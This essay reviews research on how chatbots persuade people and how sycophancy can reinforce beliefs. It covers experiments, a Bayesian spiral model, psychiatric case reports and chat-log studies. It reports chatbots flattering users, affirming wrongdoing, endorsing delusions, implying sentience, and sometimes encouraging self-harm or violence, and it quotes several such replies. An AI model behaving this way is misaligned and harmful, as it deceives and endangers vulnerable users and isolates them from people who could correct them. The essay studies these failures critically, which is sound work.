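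A better test would keep the number of facts the same and change how relevant they are. Suppose a chatbot arguing for a new railway line recites thirty accurate facts about the history of trains. If these persuade people as much as thirty facts about journey times and costs, people are treating the facts as a sign of authority. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish this explanation from the possibilities that every claim adds a little or that a larger number of claims is more likely to include one that matters to a particular person. The short replies in *Just the facts* suggest that a chatbot can persuade people without overwhelming them, at least about conspiracy theories. On balance, the experiments favour the view that chatbots persuade by argument, though people often can't tell whether the claims behind the argument are true.

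### When nobody asks the chatbot to persuade

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds. Most users give no such instruction. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked at what chatbots do by default. They took questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult topics, and generated 6,000 conversations in which a language model also played the user. They told the chatbot to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest. Another model then labelled the persuasive techniques in each reply.

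The study found at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 chatbot replies written without instructions to persuade, but its list of techniques is very broad. The most common was "logical appeal", which appeared in 69% of replies and could easily include an explanation of why a kettle needs descaling. The second was framing, or presenting information in a way that favours one interpretation, at 34%. Popular human replies to the same Reddit posts used logical appeals only 23% of the time and relied more on negative emotions and personal experience.

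When the chatbots were told to persuade, they used framing much more often, and the share of replies that encouraged the user to reflect on the question fell from about 21% to 4%. The persuasion experiments may therefore make chatbots look pushier than they usually are.

In conversations about mental health, encouragement appeared in 53% of replies, compared with 20% overall, and affirmation and compliments were also more common. Some of this comes close to suggestion, such as telling a user "you are stronger than you think" without saying why. It may also be kind and useful. But we can learn very little about how people respond to such replies from the experiments on conspiracy theories and government policy, and Poungpeth and colleagues didn't measure this, because their users were simulated.

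### Does being persuaded once make people easier to influence?

Even if chatbots persuade entirely by argument, talking to one could leave people more open to the next thing they hear. We can learn little about this from the persuasion experiments, because they mostly measured opinions on the subject the chatbot had discussed.

The nearest exceptions are measurements of belief in conspiracy theories that the chatbot did not discuss. According to the abstract of the 2024 experiment, debunking one theory also reduced belief in unrelated ones. In the 2026 experiments, promoting one theory increased belief in others. A simpler explanation than weakened judgement is that participants drew reasonable inferences from what they were told. Someone who learns that one supposed cover-up never happened has some reason to doubt others, and someone who thinks she has discovered a real one has some reason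 to suspect more. A more suggestible person should be easier to persuade in either direction, but nobody tried to persuade these participants about the other theories, so the experiments did not test this.

Participants' trust in AI did rise, by about half a point on a seven-point scale after the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had promoted a conspiracy theory, and by slightly less after debunking. More trusting people were also easier to persuade, so one conversation might make the next more effective, even if the first was full of falsehoods. That would make people more responsive to chatbots in particular. This is only a guess so far, because trusting people may differ in other ways, and the participants didn't go on to have a persuasive conversation about something else.

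Many participants in the debating experiments came back for several sessions on different political issues, and each time the software randomly assigned them a persuasive conversation or a neutral one. Hackenburg and colleagues checked that the AI's advantage over humans was already present in people's first session, and adjusted their main results for the number of earlier conversations. They could also compare people who had a persuasive AI in their first session to those who had a neutral conversation, to see which group changed their views more in the second.

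If the first group changed their views more, being persuaded by a chatbot would seem to make people easier to persuade again. The result wouldn't show whether ordinary chatting has this effect, because the other group's neutral conversation was also with a chatbot. The second session also consisted of arguments, so people may have become more willing to listen to reasons. A test of whether they had become more suggestible would have to use suggestions in the second session instead.

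## How does sycophancy strengthen what users already believe?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers usually gave the chatbot a side to argue. Without such instructions, a chatbot often takes the user's side. This sycophancy could strengthen an opinion the user already holds. Someone might start a conversation with a faint suspicion and end it convinced. Her family might then think the chatbot had given her the idea.

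### Why training rewards agreement

Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings. Developers use these ratings as a proxy for everything people want from a reply, including accuracy and fairness, but a thumbs up only records that someone liked it. *Technological folie à deux* points out that people prefer information that fits their existing beliefs and reasoning that leads to a comforting conclusion. If raters give slightly higher scores to replies that agree with them, training makes agreement more common without anyone asking for it.

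In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believed this had weakened another signal that limited sycophancy. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the update even though some of its testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

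Other kinds of training can have a similar effect. *Technological folie à deux* cites a study in which chatbots trained to be more empathetic became more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give incorrect information and confirm users' mistaken beliefs.

### How often do chatbots agree?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' answers to requests for advice with people's answers to the same requests. When people gave a clear verdict on what the advice-seeker had done or planned to do, they endorsed it 39% of the time. The models' average was about 87%, which is 48 percentage points higher. In one case that The Decoder describes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if this was all right. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are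 expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In a third test, the models responded to statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and endorsed the action 47% of the time.

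The first and third of these rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests for advice counted, and 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions. A typical model therefore explicitly approved of roughly one in ten harmful actions, rather than nearly half. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret a neutral reply as approval, so the lower figure may understate how much encouragement users receive.

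Other researchers have measured agreement on questions with a correct answer. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases involving medical and mathematical questions, though models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. In another study, models agreed with users' stated wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

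These figures are mostly for models of GPT-4o's generation, which companies have since replaced several times. Augustin and colleagues cite evidence that sycophancy is still a problem in newer models, but the rates for chatbots in use in late 2026 could be considerably higher or lower.

*When the market asks no price* summarises a test called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed both sides in 48% of moral conflicts. If both people in a quarrel can get a chatbot to agree with them, neither can use its agreement to judge who is right.

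### What is a chatbot's agreement worth?

Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbour has been moving the fence between their gardens by a few centimetres a year. He asks a chatbot about it on five evenings in one week, and each time it agrees that this sounds likely. How sure should he be after the fifth answer?

The answer depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to agree if he is right than if he is wrong. Suppose he believes it is twice as likely. By Bayes' rule, each agreement then doubles his odds. He starts at 1 to 9, so the five agreements take him to 32 to 9, which is a probability of 32 in 41, or about 78%.

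If the chatbot would have agreed whatever the neighbour had done, its agreement is not evidence of what the neighbour did. Each reply multiplies his odds by one, so he should still put the probability at 10%. He did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot was more likely to agree if he was right.

Two to one is a plausible ratio for a single agreement. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with 51% of people who were in the wrong. If they sided with everyone who was in the right, they would be about twice as likely to agree with someone in the right as with someone in the wrong. The man's bigger mistake is to count five agreements as five independent pieces of evidence. If the chatbot agreed on Monday because it tends to agree with him, it will probably agree again on Tuesday for the same reason.

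Some suspicion would protect him in this case. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot agrees with everything. If it doesn't, he thinks it is honest and agrees 80% of the time when he is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong. An honest chatbot would rarely agree five times in a row, so the five agreements should leave him about 96% sure that this one agrees with everything. His belief about the fence should rise only from 10% to about 13%.

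Batista and Griffiths analyse a subtler kind of agreement, in which the chatbot offers examples that fit whatever the user has just proposed. Suppose a hundred people each think there is a 10% chance that the fence is moving. Ten of them propose to the chatbot that it is, and the other ninety propose that it isn't. If they all keep to their first proposal, the chatbot's examples will gradually make the ten almost certain that the fence is moving and the ninety almost certain that it isn't. The average belief is still 10%, so as a group they have learned nothing about the fence, although nearly all of them feel better informed.

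### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle based on one that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. Participants stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 then showed them another sequence that followed the rule, and they could revise their guess. They made three guesses in all.

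In some groups the researchers told GPT-5.1 how to choose the sequences, and in one group they left the choice to the model.

| Sequences shown | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by GPT-5.1 without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

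People who saw number sequences that GPT-5.1 chose on its own became slightly more confident in guesses that were nearly always wrong. Random sequences helped far more, because a sequence such as 10, 4, 22 immediately shows that the numbers needn't increase by two.

In a fifth group, the researchers instructed GPT-5.1 to be enthusiastic and to make people feel intelligent. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the share with the uninstructed model, though the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. There is no sign that praise prevented people from finding the rule. Those who missed it seem to have done so because they never saw a sequence that contradicted their guess.

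Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that GPT-5.1 may have chosen such sequences for reasons other than pleasing people. For example, 8, 10, 12 is an obvious continuation of 2, 4, 6 when someone has guessed that the numbers increase by two. Dropout was also uneven, with 16% of the people shown random sequences giving no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those shown sequences that fitted their guess. This is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points. But a number puzzle has no emotional stakes, and a rise of 5 points over three guesses is far from a delusion.

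### Quarrels and politics

Cheng and colleagues studied agreement on more personal matters in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a quarrel based on a Reddit post. Forum users had judged the post's writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people talked to a chatbot for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic with some people and critical with others.

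Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right. Those who had received sycophantic replies rated themselves 2.04 and 1.53 points higher in the imagined quarrels, and 1.04 points higher in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45 and 1.03 points in the imagined quarrels and 0.49 points in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

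These effects are large for such short exchanges, but they don't show that agreement made anyone surer than before. The experiments had no neutral group, so much of the difference may have come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. The effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with asking nobody, could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

In the experiments, a warm, human-like style influenced people's judgement of the quarrel no more than a neutral, machine-like one. Telling people that a human had written the reply made them trust it more but didn't change its influence, so the label mattered less than it does in hypnosis. Sycophantic replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, as we would expect if they were treating its approval as evidence. These replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so people may simply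 have had less reason to feel guilty.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first said how strongly they supported a policy such as gun control and how certain they were, then had a short conversation with a chatbot. Agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. These results are better evidence than the quarrel experiments that agreement itself strengthens beliefs. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were also more inclined to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy.

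Rathje and colleagues then separated the effects of agreeable chatbots' one-sided facts from those of their validation. The facts accounted for the effect on extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Similarly, chatbots in the persuasion experiments lost most of their influence without facts. If flattery made people more suggestible, we might expect it to make them more certain even without the facts.

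People were poor judges of which chatbots to distrust, considering the sycophantic ones unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described a sycophantic chatbot as fair or honest. They trusted it 6% to 9% more than a critical one and were 13% more willing to come back to it. Users may well make the same mistake as the man with the fence, and companies have little commercial reason to correct it.

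Conlon and Schwardmann found a different result with a larger set of decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they gave AI advice to 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic, flattering people and offering more reasons for what they were already inclined to do. Yet on average the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed for the paper had failed to predict.

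One possible explanation is that people already know the reasons for their own view. If a chatbot gives four reasons for it and two against, only the two against may be new to them. Rathje and colleagues' sycophantic chatbots presented one-sided facts, whereas this AI's advice was only tilted towards the user. If this explanation is correct, mild sycophancy may do little harm in an ordinary decision, and the danger is in conversations that never mention the other side.

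### Can a perfectly rational user spiral?

Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show what happens over weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used a mathematical model to study longer conversations. A simulated user tries to work out which of two claims is true, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". The first claim is true in the simulations, but the user initially gives each a 50% probability.

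In each round of the conversation, the user voices one of the claims at random, weighted by her current belief, so if she is 70% sure of a claim, she has a 70% chance of voicing it. The chatbot then privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. It reports one of them, and the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

When the chatbot is impartial, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report, true or false, would most increase the user's belief in the claim she just voiced. The researchers varied the proportion of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in ten-point steps and simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

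At first the user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so each report multiplies her odds by 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of the claim it supports. To become 99% sure of the false claim, she needs to hear twelve more reports for it than against it. With an impartial chatbot, this happens only by chance, in less than 1% of conversations. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, it happens in half of them, because the chatbot supports whichever claim she voices, which makes her more likely to voice it again. The rate was reliably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

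The researchers also simulated a chatbot that made random claims instead of flattering ones. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every setting, because its false claims didn't follow the user's opinion.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, the chatbot could report only true evidence but could still choose which piece to report. This reduced the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them. If the user voices the false claim, an impartial chatbot reports evidence for it 40% of the time. A sycophantic one can do so whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the claim, which happens 64% of the time. Since everything it reports is true, checking each statement for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

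The second remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She then stopped taking its reports at face value and used the conversation to work out both how sycophantic it was and which claim was true. Spirals became much rarer. They were most of a problem when the chatbot was moderately sycophantic. When 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were reliably more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user noticed the sycophancy and stopped believing the chatbot. The man with the fence had an easier task, because he suspected the chatbot of agreeing with everything, and five agreements were enough to expose it.

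The remedies partly interfered with each other. A sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth was more dangerous to warned users than one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces for users to detect. Even so, warned users were better off than unwarned ones with either kind of chatbot.

The model shows that a spiral doesn't require a trance, a mental illness or careless reasoning. How often real people would spiral is much less clear. The simulated user has no family, search engine or doctor. She also starts out giving the false claim a 50% chance of being true, while most people would start far lower for the sort of belief that makes the news. If she started at 10%, she would at first voice the false claim in about one round in ten, and in the other nine a sycophantic reply would support the truth. In the model, sycophantic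 replies would therefore usually lead her away from the false claim. But a real person excited by an unlikely idea may bring it up every evening, as the man did with his fence, and the chatbot would then keep supporting it.

Chandra and colleagues call their ideal user an upper bound on how well humans can resist sycophantic chatbots. This seems too strong, since a stubborn person who ignores a chatbot is safer than a perfect reasoner who trusts it. They also estimate that real models respond sycophantically 50% to 70% of the time, based on the study that found a rate of 58.2%. The narrower figure of 14.7%, for abandoning a correct answer, may be closer to what they mean by a sycophantic reply. At that rate, their model would still produce some spirals, but far fewer.

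### Two clinical accounts of the feedback loop

Psychiatrists have described similar loops that involve emotions and relationships as well as evidence. *Technological folie à deux* takes its name from a condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In its account, a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot confirms it in a confident, sympathetic tone. The user becomes surer, and her next message reflects this. Because the model generates each reply from the conversation so far, her stronger belief influences the next reply, which is likely to go further.

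A second loop involves the user's relationship with the chatbot. The chatbot's sympathy can strengthen her impression that it understands her, and she may come to prefer it to people, who can reject her or want something in return. If she sees her friends less, fewer people can tell her that the suspicion is unfounded. Chandra and colleagues' model doesn't include this loop because its user is isolated from the beginning.

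Augustin and colleagues propose an "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have been through one. They think three features of chatbots combine to produce it: sycophancy; linguistic alignment, in which the chatbot imitates the user's words and sentence structure; and "hyperpersonalised generation", in which it develops the user's own ideas and history into new material. Each can occur without the others. If the man mentions that his neighbour used to be a surveyor, a chatbot could agree that this is suspicious, adopt his habit of calling the neighbour "the Colonel", or work out a plan by which a surveyor might steal a garden.

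Some evidence supports each feature. In an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot adapted its language strongly to the user's first message, and users gradually wrote more like the chatbot in some respects, such as their use of pronouns. Irrelevant details can also influence models' responses. When researchers gave GPT-4o a sentence about a man who likes yellow and asked it to complete the next one with his job, it made him a school bus driver. Similarly, a chatbot might incorporate a user's incidental remark into their theory. Other research suggests that models are more sycophantic when people state a belief with certainty and in the first person. If so, users would receive more agreement as they became surer, making the loop stronger than in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the rate of sycophancy stays the same.

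Augustin and colleagues present the combination as a hypothesis, and no experiment has tested whether the three features together do more than sycophancy alone. Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm style made no difference is slight evidence that style matters less than content. But warmth isn't imitation, and the participants who read warm replies read only one each. Someone who has talked every night for two months to a chatbot that writes as she does might respond differently.

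### Simulated users and psychotic prompts

Researchers can't ethically try to make people delusional, so they have tested chatbots on simulated users. *Technological folie à deux* reports 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a person and another played the chatbot. Researchers told the simulated person to be more or less paranoid and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. Each side's paranoia increased the other's.

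The effect on the chatbot suggests that GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, adapts to a paranoid user in ways that might not help. The effect on the "user" is harder to interpret, because that was also GPT-4o-mini. A model trained to go along with people may go along with another model too, and a real person might have objected or closed the window. The researchers had also told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so their behavior doesn't show how often an ordinary chatbot would do it.

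Other tests use written prompts instead of simulated conversations. Augustin and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated some chatbot replies to messages with psychotic content as inappropriate or only partly appropriate. Such tests help developers find faults before vulnerable people encounter them, but they don't measure whether a real patient would believe the replies.

### Whose suggestion is it?

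Hypnotists introduce the ideas they suggest, such as that an arm is too stiff to bend, but in a sycophantic conversation the idea usually comes from the user. Augustin and colleagues make a similar point about the comparison with folie à deux, which they accept only as a metaphor. In their view, the user and the chatbot build the delusion together, with no dominant partner passing on ready-made beliefs.

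Self-suggestion is a closer comparison. In the early twentieth century, the French pharmacist Émile Coué had his patients repeat to themselves that they were getting better and better every day. They knew the words were coming from themselves, whereas the man with the fence hears his own theory back in better prose and takes it for a second opinion. If he becomes more certain because he thinks someone independent has examined the matter, he has made a mistake about evidence, and we don't need suggestion to explain it. A reply that only told him to trust his instincts would be closer to a suggestion, since it gives no reason. Judging by Rathje and colleagues' results, he would probably enjoy such a reply without becoming much surer.

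The contrast with hypnosis weakens once the chatbot starts adding details of its own. In the transcript Lopez analysed, the chatbot supplied nearly all the details of the user's new identity. After agreeing with the man about the fence for a week, a chatbot might suggest that the neighbour has probably moved the drains too. If he accepts this more readily than he would have on the first evening, he has become more suggestible, at least towards this chatbot. The increase in trust that Cheng and colleagues measured makes this plausible, but they didn't then give their participants a new false detail.

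Sycophancy might make users less suggestible to other people. When the man was 10% sure that the fence had moved, he would probably have accepted his wife's remark that it looks the same as ever, but at 78% he is more likely to go outside and measure it.

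## What do the recorded cases and conversation logs show?

Psychiatrists, journalists and researchers have documented people whose beliefs grew during long conversations with chatbots. Nobody can rerun such a case without the chatbot to see what would have happened, but a detailed record can show who introduced a belief. It may also show whether the person became more ready to accept new claims, or had experiences that felt involuntary, as responses to hypnosis often do.

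### Ms. A and her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She understood how language models work but had never used a chatbot. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for diagnosed depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, but she had never been psychotic or manic.

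She began using GPT-4o while on call, after losing about 36 hours of sleep. Along with more mundane requests, she asked it to help her find out whether her brother had left an AI version of himself for her to discover. During another sleepless night, she gave it more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information, and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that fully downloading his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and told her that she could use emerging "digital resurrection tools" to build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her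 and that she could communicate with her brother. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after seven days.

Ms. A had the idea before the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot made it seem more plausible, partly by giving reasons, such as the list of online traces. It gave no reason when it wrote about being at the edge of something, which is closer to a suggestion. She had also asked for magical realism, so some of the replies may have been fiction.

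She went from asking a question to being convinced in one night, which could mean that she was becoming more willing to accept what the chatbot wrote. But Pierre and colleagues also list her lack of sleep, the stimulant and her self-described tendency to magical thinking as risk factors for psychosis, and any of these might have led to her conviction.

Her second episode fits the idea of growing suggestibility less well. After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5, and used it for a kind of therapy. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after sleeping badly while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. This time she also thought ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Pierre and colleagues write that these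 delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Someone who had become more willing to accept whatever a chatbot wrote would be unlikely to decide that it was attacking her. The report also describes no action or sensation that the chatbot suggested and that she then experienced as involuntary.

### A theory of everything

Ms. A's psychiatrists could consult her chat logs, but Anthony Tan's account, *Surviving AI Psychosis*, relies on his memory. Tan, a technology founder who had written a master's thesis on how people become attached to AI companions, started discussing philosophy with ChatGPT in September 2024. He was already worried about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to follow human values and instructions. He decided to solve it by devising a moral framework that people and machines could share.

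ChatGPT praised the idea and, by his account, validated every connection he made. He came to look forward to their nightly discussions, which lasted one to two hours, and felt increasingly essential to humanity's survival. The framework turned into a belief that everything is conscious or could be. He was also disturbed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation hypothesis, and sometimes wondered on campus whether the people around him were real. By the end he was putting scraps of packaging on his bedside table to give them the status of persons.

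In December he became convinced that the CIA, the Chinese Communist Party and a superintelligent AI were watching him. He sent strange messages to his friends, who persuaded him to go to hospital. There he believed that Chinese agents were controlling his parents and that a robotic therapy cat was plotting to kill an elderly patient, whom he took for Donald Trump. He recovered after about three weeks.

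Tan acknowledges other possible triggers. He had exams coming up and a crush on a friend, he hadn't slept for a few days, and he had eaten cannabis to help him sleep. He had also had a similar but milder breakdown before. He still thinks ChatGPT played a central role, because the themes of his delusions came directly from their conversations. But he brought the alignment project to ChatGPT himself, and the simulation hypothesis came from Bostrom. By his account, the chatbot contributed mainly by approving of his ideas and helping him connect them.

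He also proposes a sequence, based partly on stories he heard in a support group. People first learn to trust a chatbot because it is useful for ordinary tasks. It then unsettles their view of the world, usually through spirituality, metaphysics or conspiracy theories, and finally convinces them that they are special. In effect, he claims that users become readier to accept what the chatbot writes because they trust it. The stories come from people who already blame chatbots for what happened, so they can't show how often that trust leads to harm.

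In December, Tan believed things that he would probably have laughed at in September. But nobody seems to have suggested to him that the cat was an assassin, and he resisted some accurate information, such as a reminder that he was in a psychiatric ward, which came from someone he took for the Devil. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change despite conflicting evidence. A deluded person may therefore quickly accept anything that fits the delusion and reject almost everything else, which differs from being generally suggestible. Some feelings did come over Tan involuntarily, such as the gratitude that made him cry over a hamburger, but he doesn't describe them as a response to ChatGPT telling him what to feel.

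### Encouraging what the user already planned

In 2023 a court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 21, to nine years for breaking into Windsor Castle and declaring that he wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had a companion called Sarai on Replika, an app that offers AI friends and partners. According to Deccan Herald, he spent weeks telling Sarai his plans. He had the delusion that he was a sniper, and Sarai agreed that he was well trained instead of correcting him.

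Chail seems to have introduced the plan, since he told Sarai about it. Sarai's praise may have made him more determined, but to know that, we would need to know what he would have done without it, as with the people who reached for the snake in Orne and Evans's experiment. The newspaper's short account doesn't describe how his beliefs changed over those weeks, and it gives no sign that he felt his actions were involuntary.

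Lawsuits can put more of a conversation on record, though lawyers choose the extracts to support their case. In November 2025 several families and users sued OpenAI, including the family of Zane Shamblin, who had died by suicide. The news article *ChatGPT told them they were special* quotes chat logs included in the family's suit. When Shamblin avoided contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT wrote, "you don't owe anyone your presence just because a 'calendar' said birthday". It added that he felt guilty but also "real", and that feeling real mattered more than a forced text message.

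The suits allege that ChatGPT used manipulative tactics designed to keep people engaged, and that these tactics harmed several people who were otherwise mentally healthy. They also allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute. In the exchange about the birthday, Shamblin was already avoiding his mother, and ChatGPT told him that this was all right. Its influence would look much greater if it had suggested keeping his distance in an earlier conversation, but the exchange doesn't show whether it had. The exchange also concerns a decision and a feeling of guilt, and nothing in it resembles an involuntary response.

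### The logs of 19 users

A single case doesn't show how typical an exchange was, even of that person's own conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined complete logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say that AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions.

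The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. One participant accounted for 31% of the messages. Only four people gave their age and sex, and the researchers had no information about medical diagnoses beyond what participants mentioned.

After reading samples of the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing romantic interest or endorsing a delusion. They then had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes to every message, using the three preceding messages as context. To check the results, they had three people rate each of 560 messages. The model's decisions matched the majority of the raters 78% of the time. This gives a kappa of 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.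 The raters' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.61.

The table shows how often the model flagged some of the main behaviours, averaged across participants so that heavy users don't dominate the averages. The last column shows how many of the messages it flagged in the check were confirmed by most of the human raters.

| Behaviour | Share of messages | Flagged messages that raters confirmed |
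|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims abilities it lacks | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

Some of these figures are probably too high. The team checked Gemini's labels on a sample of messages, half of them flagged by Gemini and the other 280 picked at random. In the random half, Gemini found the behaviour in question 49 times, while a majority of the human raters found it only 25 times. The figure for grand significance is especially doubtful, because the raters rejected most of the flagged examples. The figures for affirmation and claims of sentience seem more reliable. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool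 only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to read.

Even with a generous allowance for error, the chatbots in these logs constantly affirmed their users and often joined in their delusions. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and 15 sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest in it.

### What came before long conversations?

Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued for longer after some kinds of message. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

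This might mean that declarations of love keep people talking. But someone in love with a chatbot has reasons both to write such messages and to keep talking. The same pattern would also appear if participants who had romantic conversations tended to have longer ones in general, because the analysis didn't compare each user only with themselves. The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user did so. We would expect this from a program that goes along with the user, although the estimate also reflects the tendency of romantic exchanges to last more than one message.

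Longer conversations would give a chatbot more opportunities to make suggestions. They wouldn't show that each suggestion had become more effective.

### Suicidal and violent statements

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as containing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal or self-harming statements and 82 about violence towards others. Moore and colleagues then calculated how often certain responses appeared within the three messages after each statement.

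After suicidal statements, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66% of cases. In 56% it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help, and in about 10% it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After violent statements, it acknowledged the feelings in 60% of cases and discouraged violence in 17%. It encouraged violence in a third of cases according to the paper's introduction and one of its charts, though a sentence in the results gives 17%.

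People confirmed the users' statements, but Gemini classified the chatbots' responses, and it was poor at recognising encouragement. Raters confirmed only three of ten messages it had flagged as facilitating self-harm, and three of ten it had flagged as facilitating violence. The true rates of encouragement may therefore be much lower. Most of the users' statements also came from very few people. Only two participants made five or more violent statements, and three made five or more suicidal ones.

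Some of the responses were nonetheless appalling. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill those responsible. The chatbot advised him to try to bring her back first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", to do it with her beside him. The user brought up the violence first, but the chatbot made it seem almost romantic by working it into a story. One of the 19 participants died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. We can't tell from the log what that person would have done without the replies.

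### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded that the researchers had studied a small group, selected because they had reported harm or delusional conversations (Business Standard, 2026). The company said the results don't reflect typical use or the performance of its newest models. It had supported the research by providing access to its tools, and Moore and colleagues also acknowledge a gift from OpenAI.

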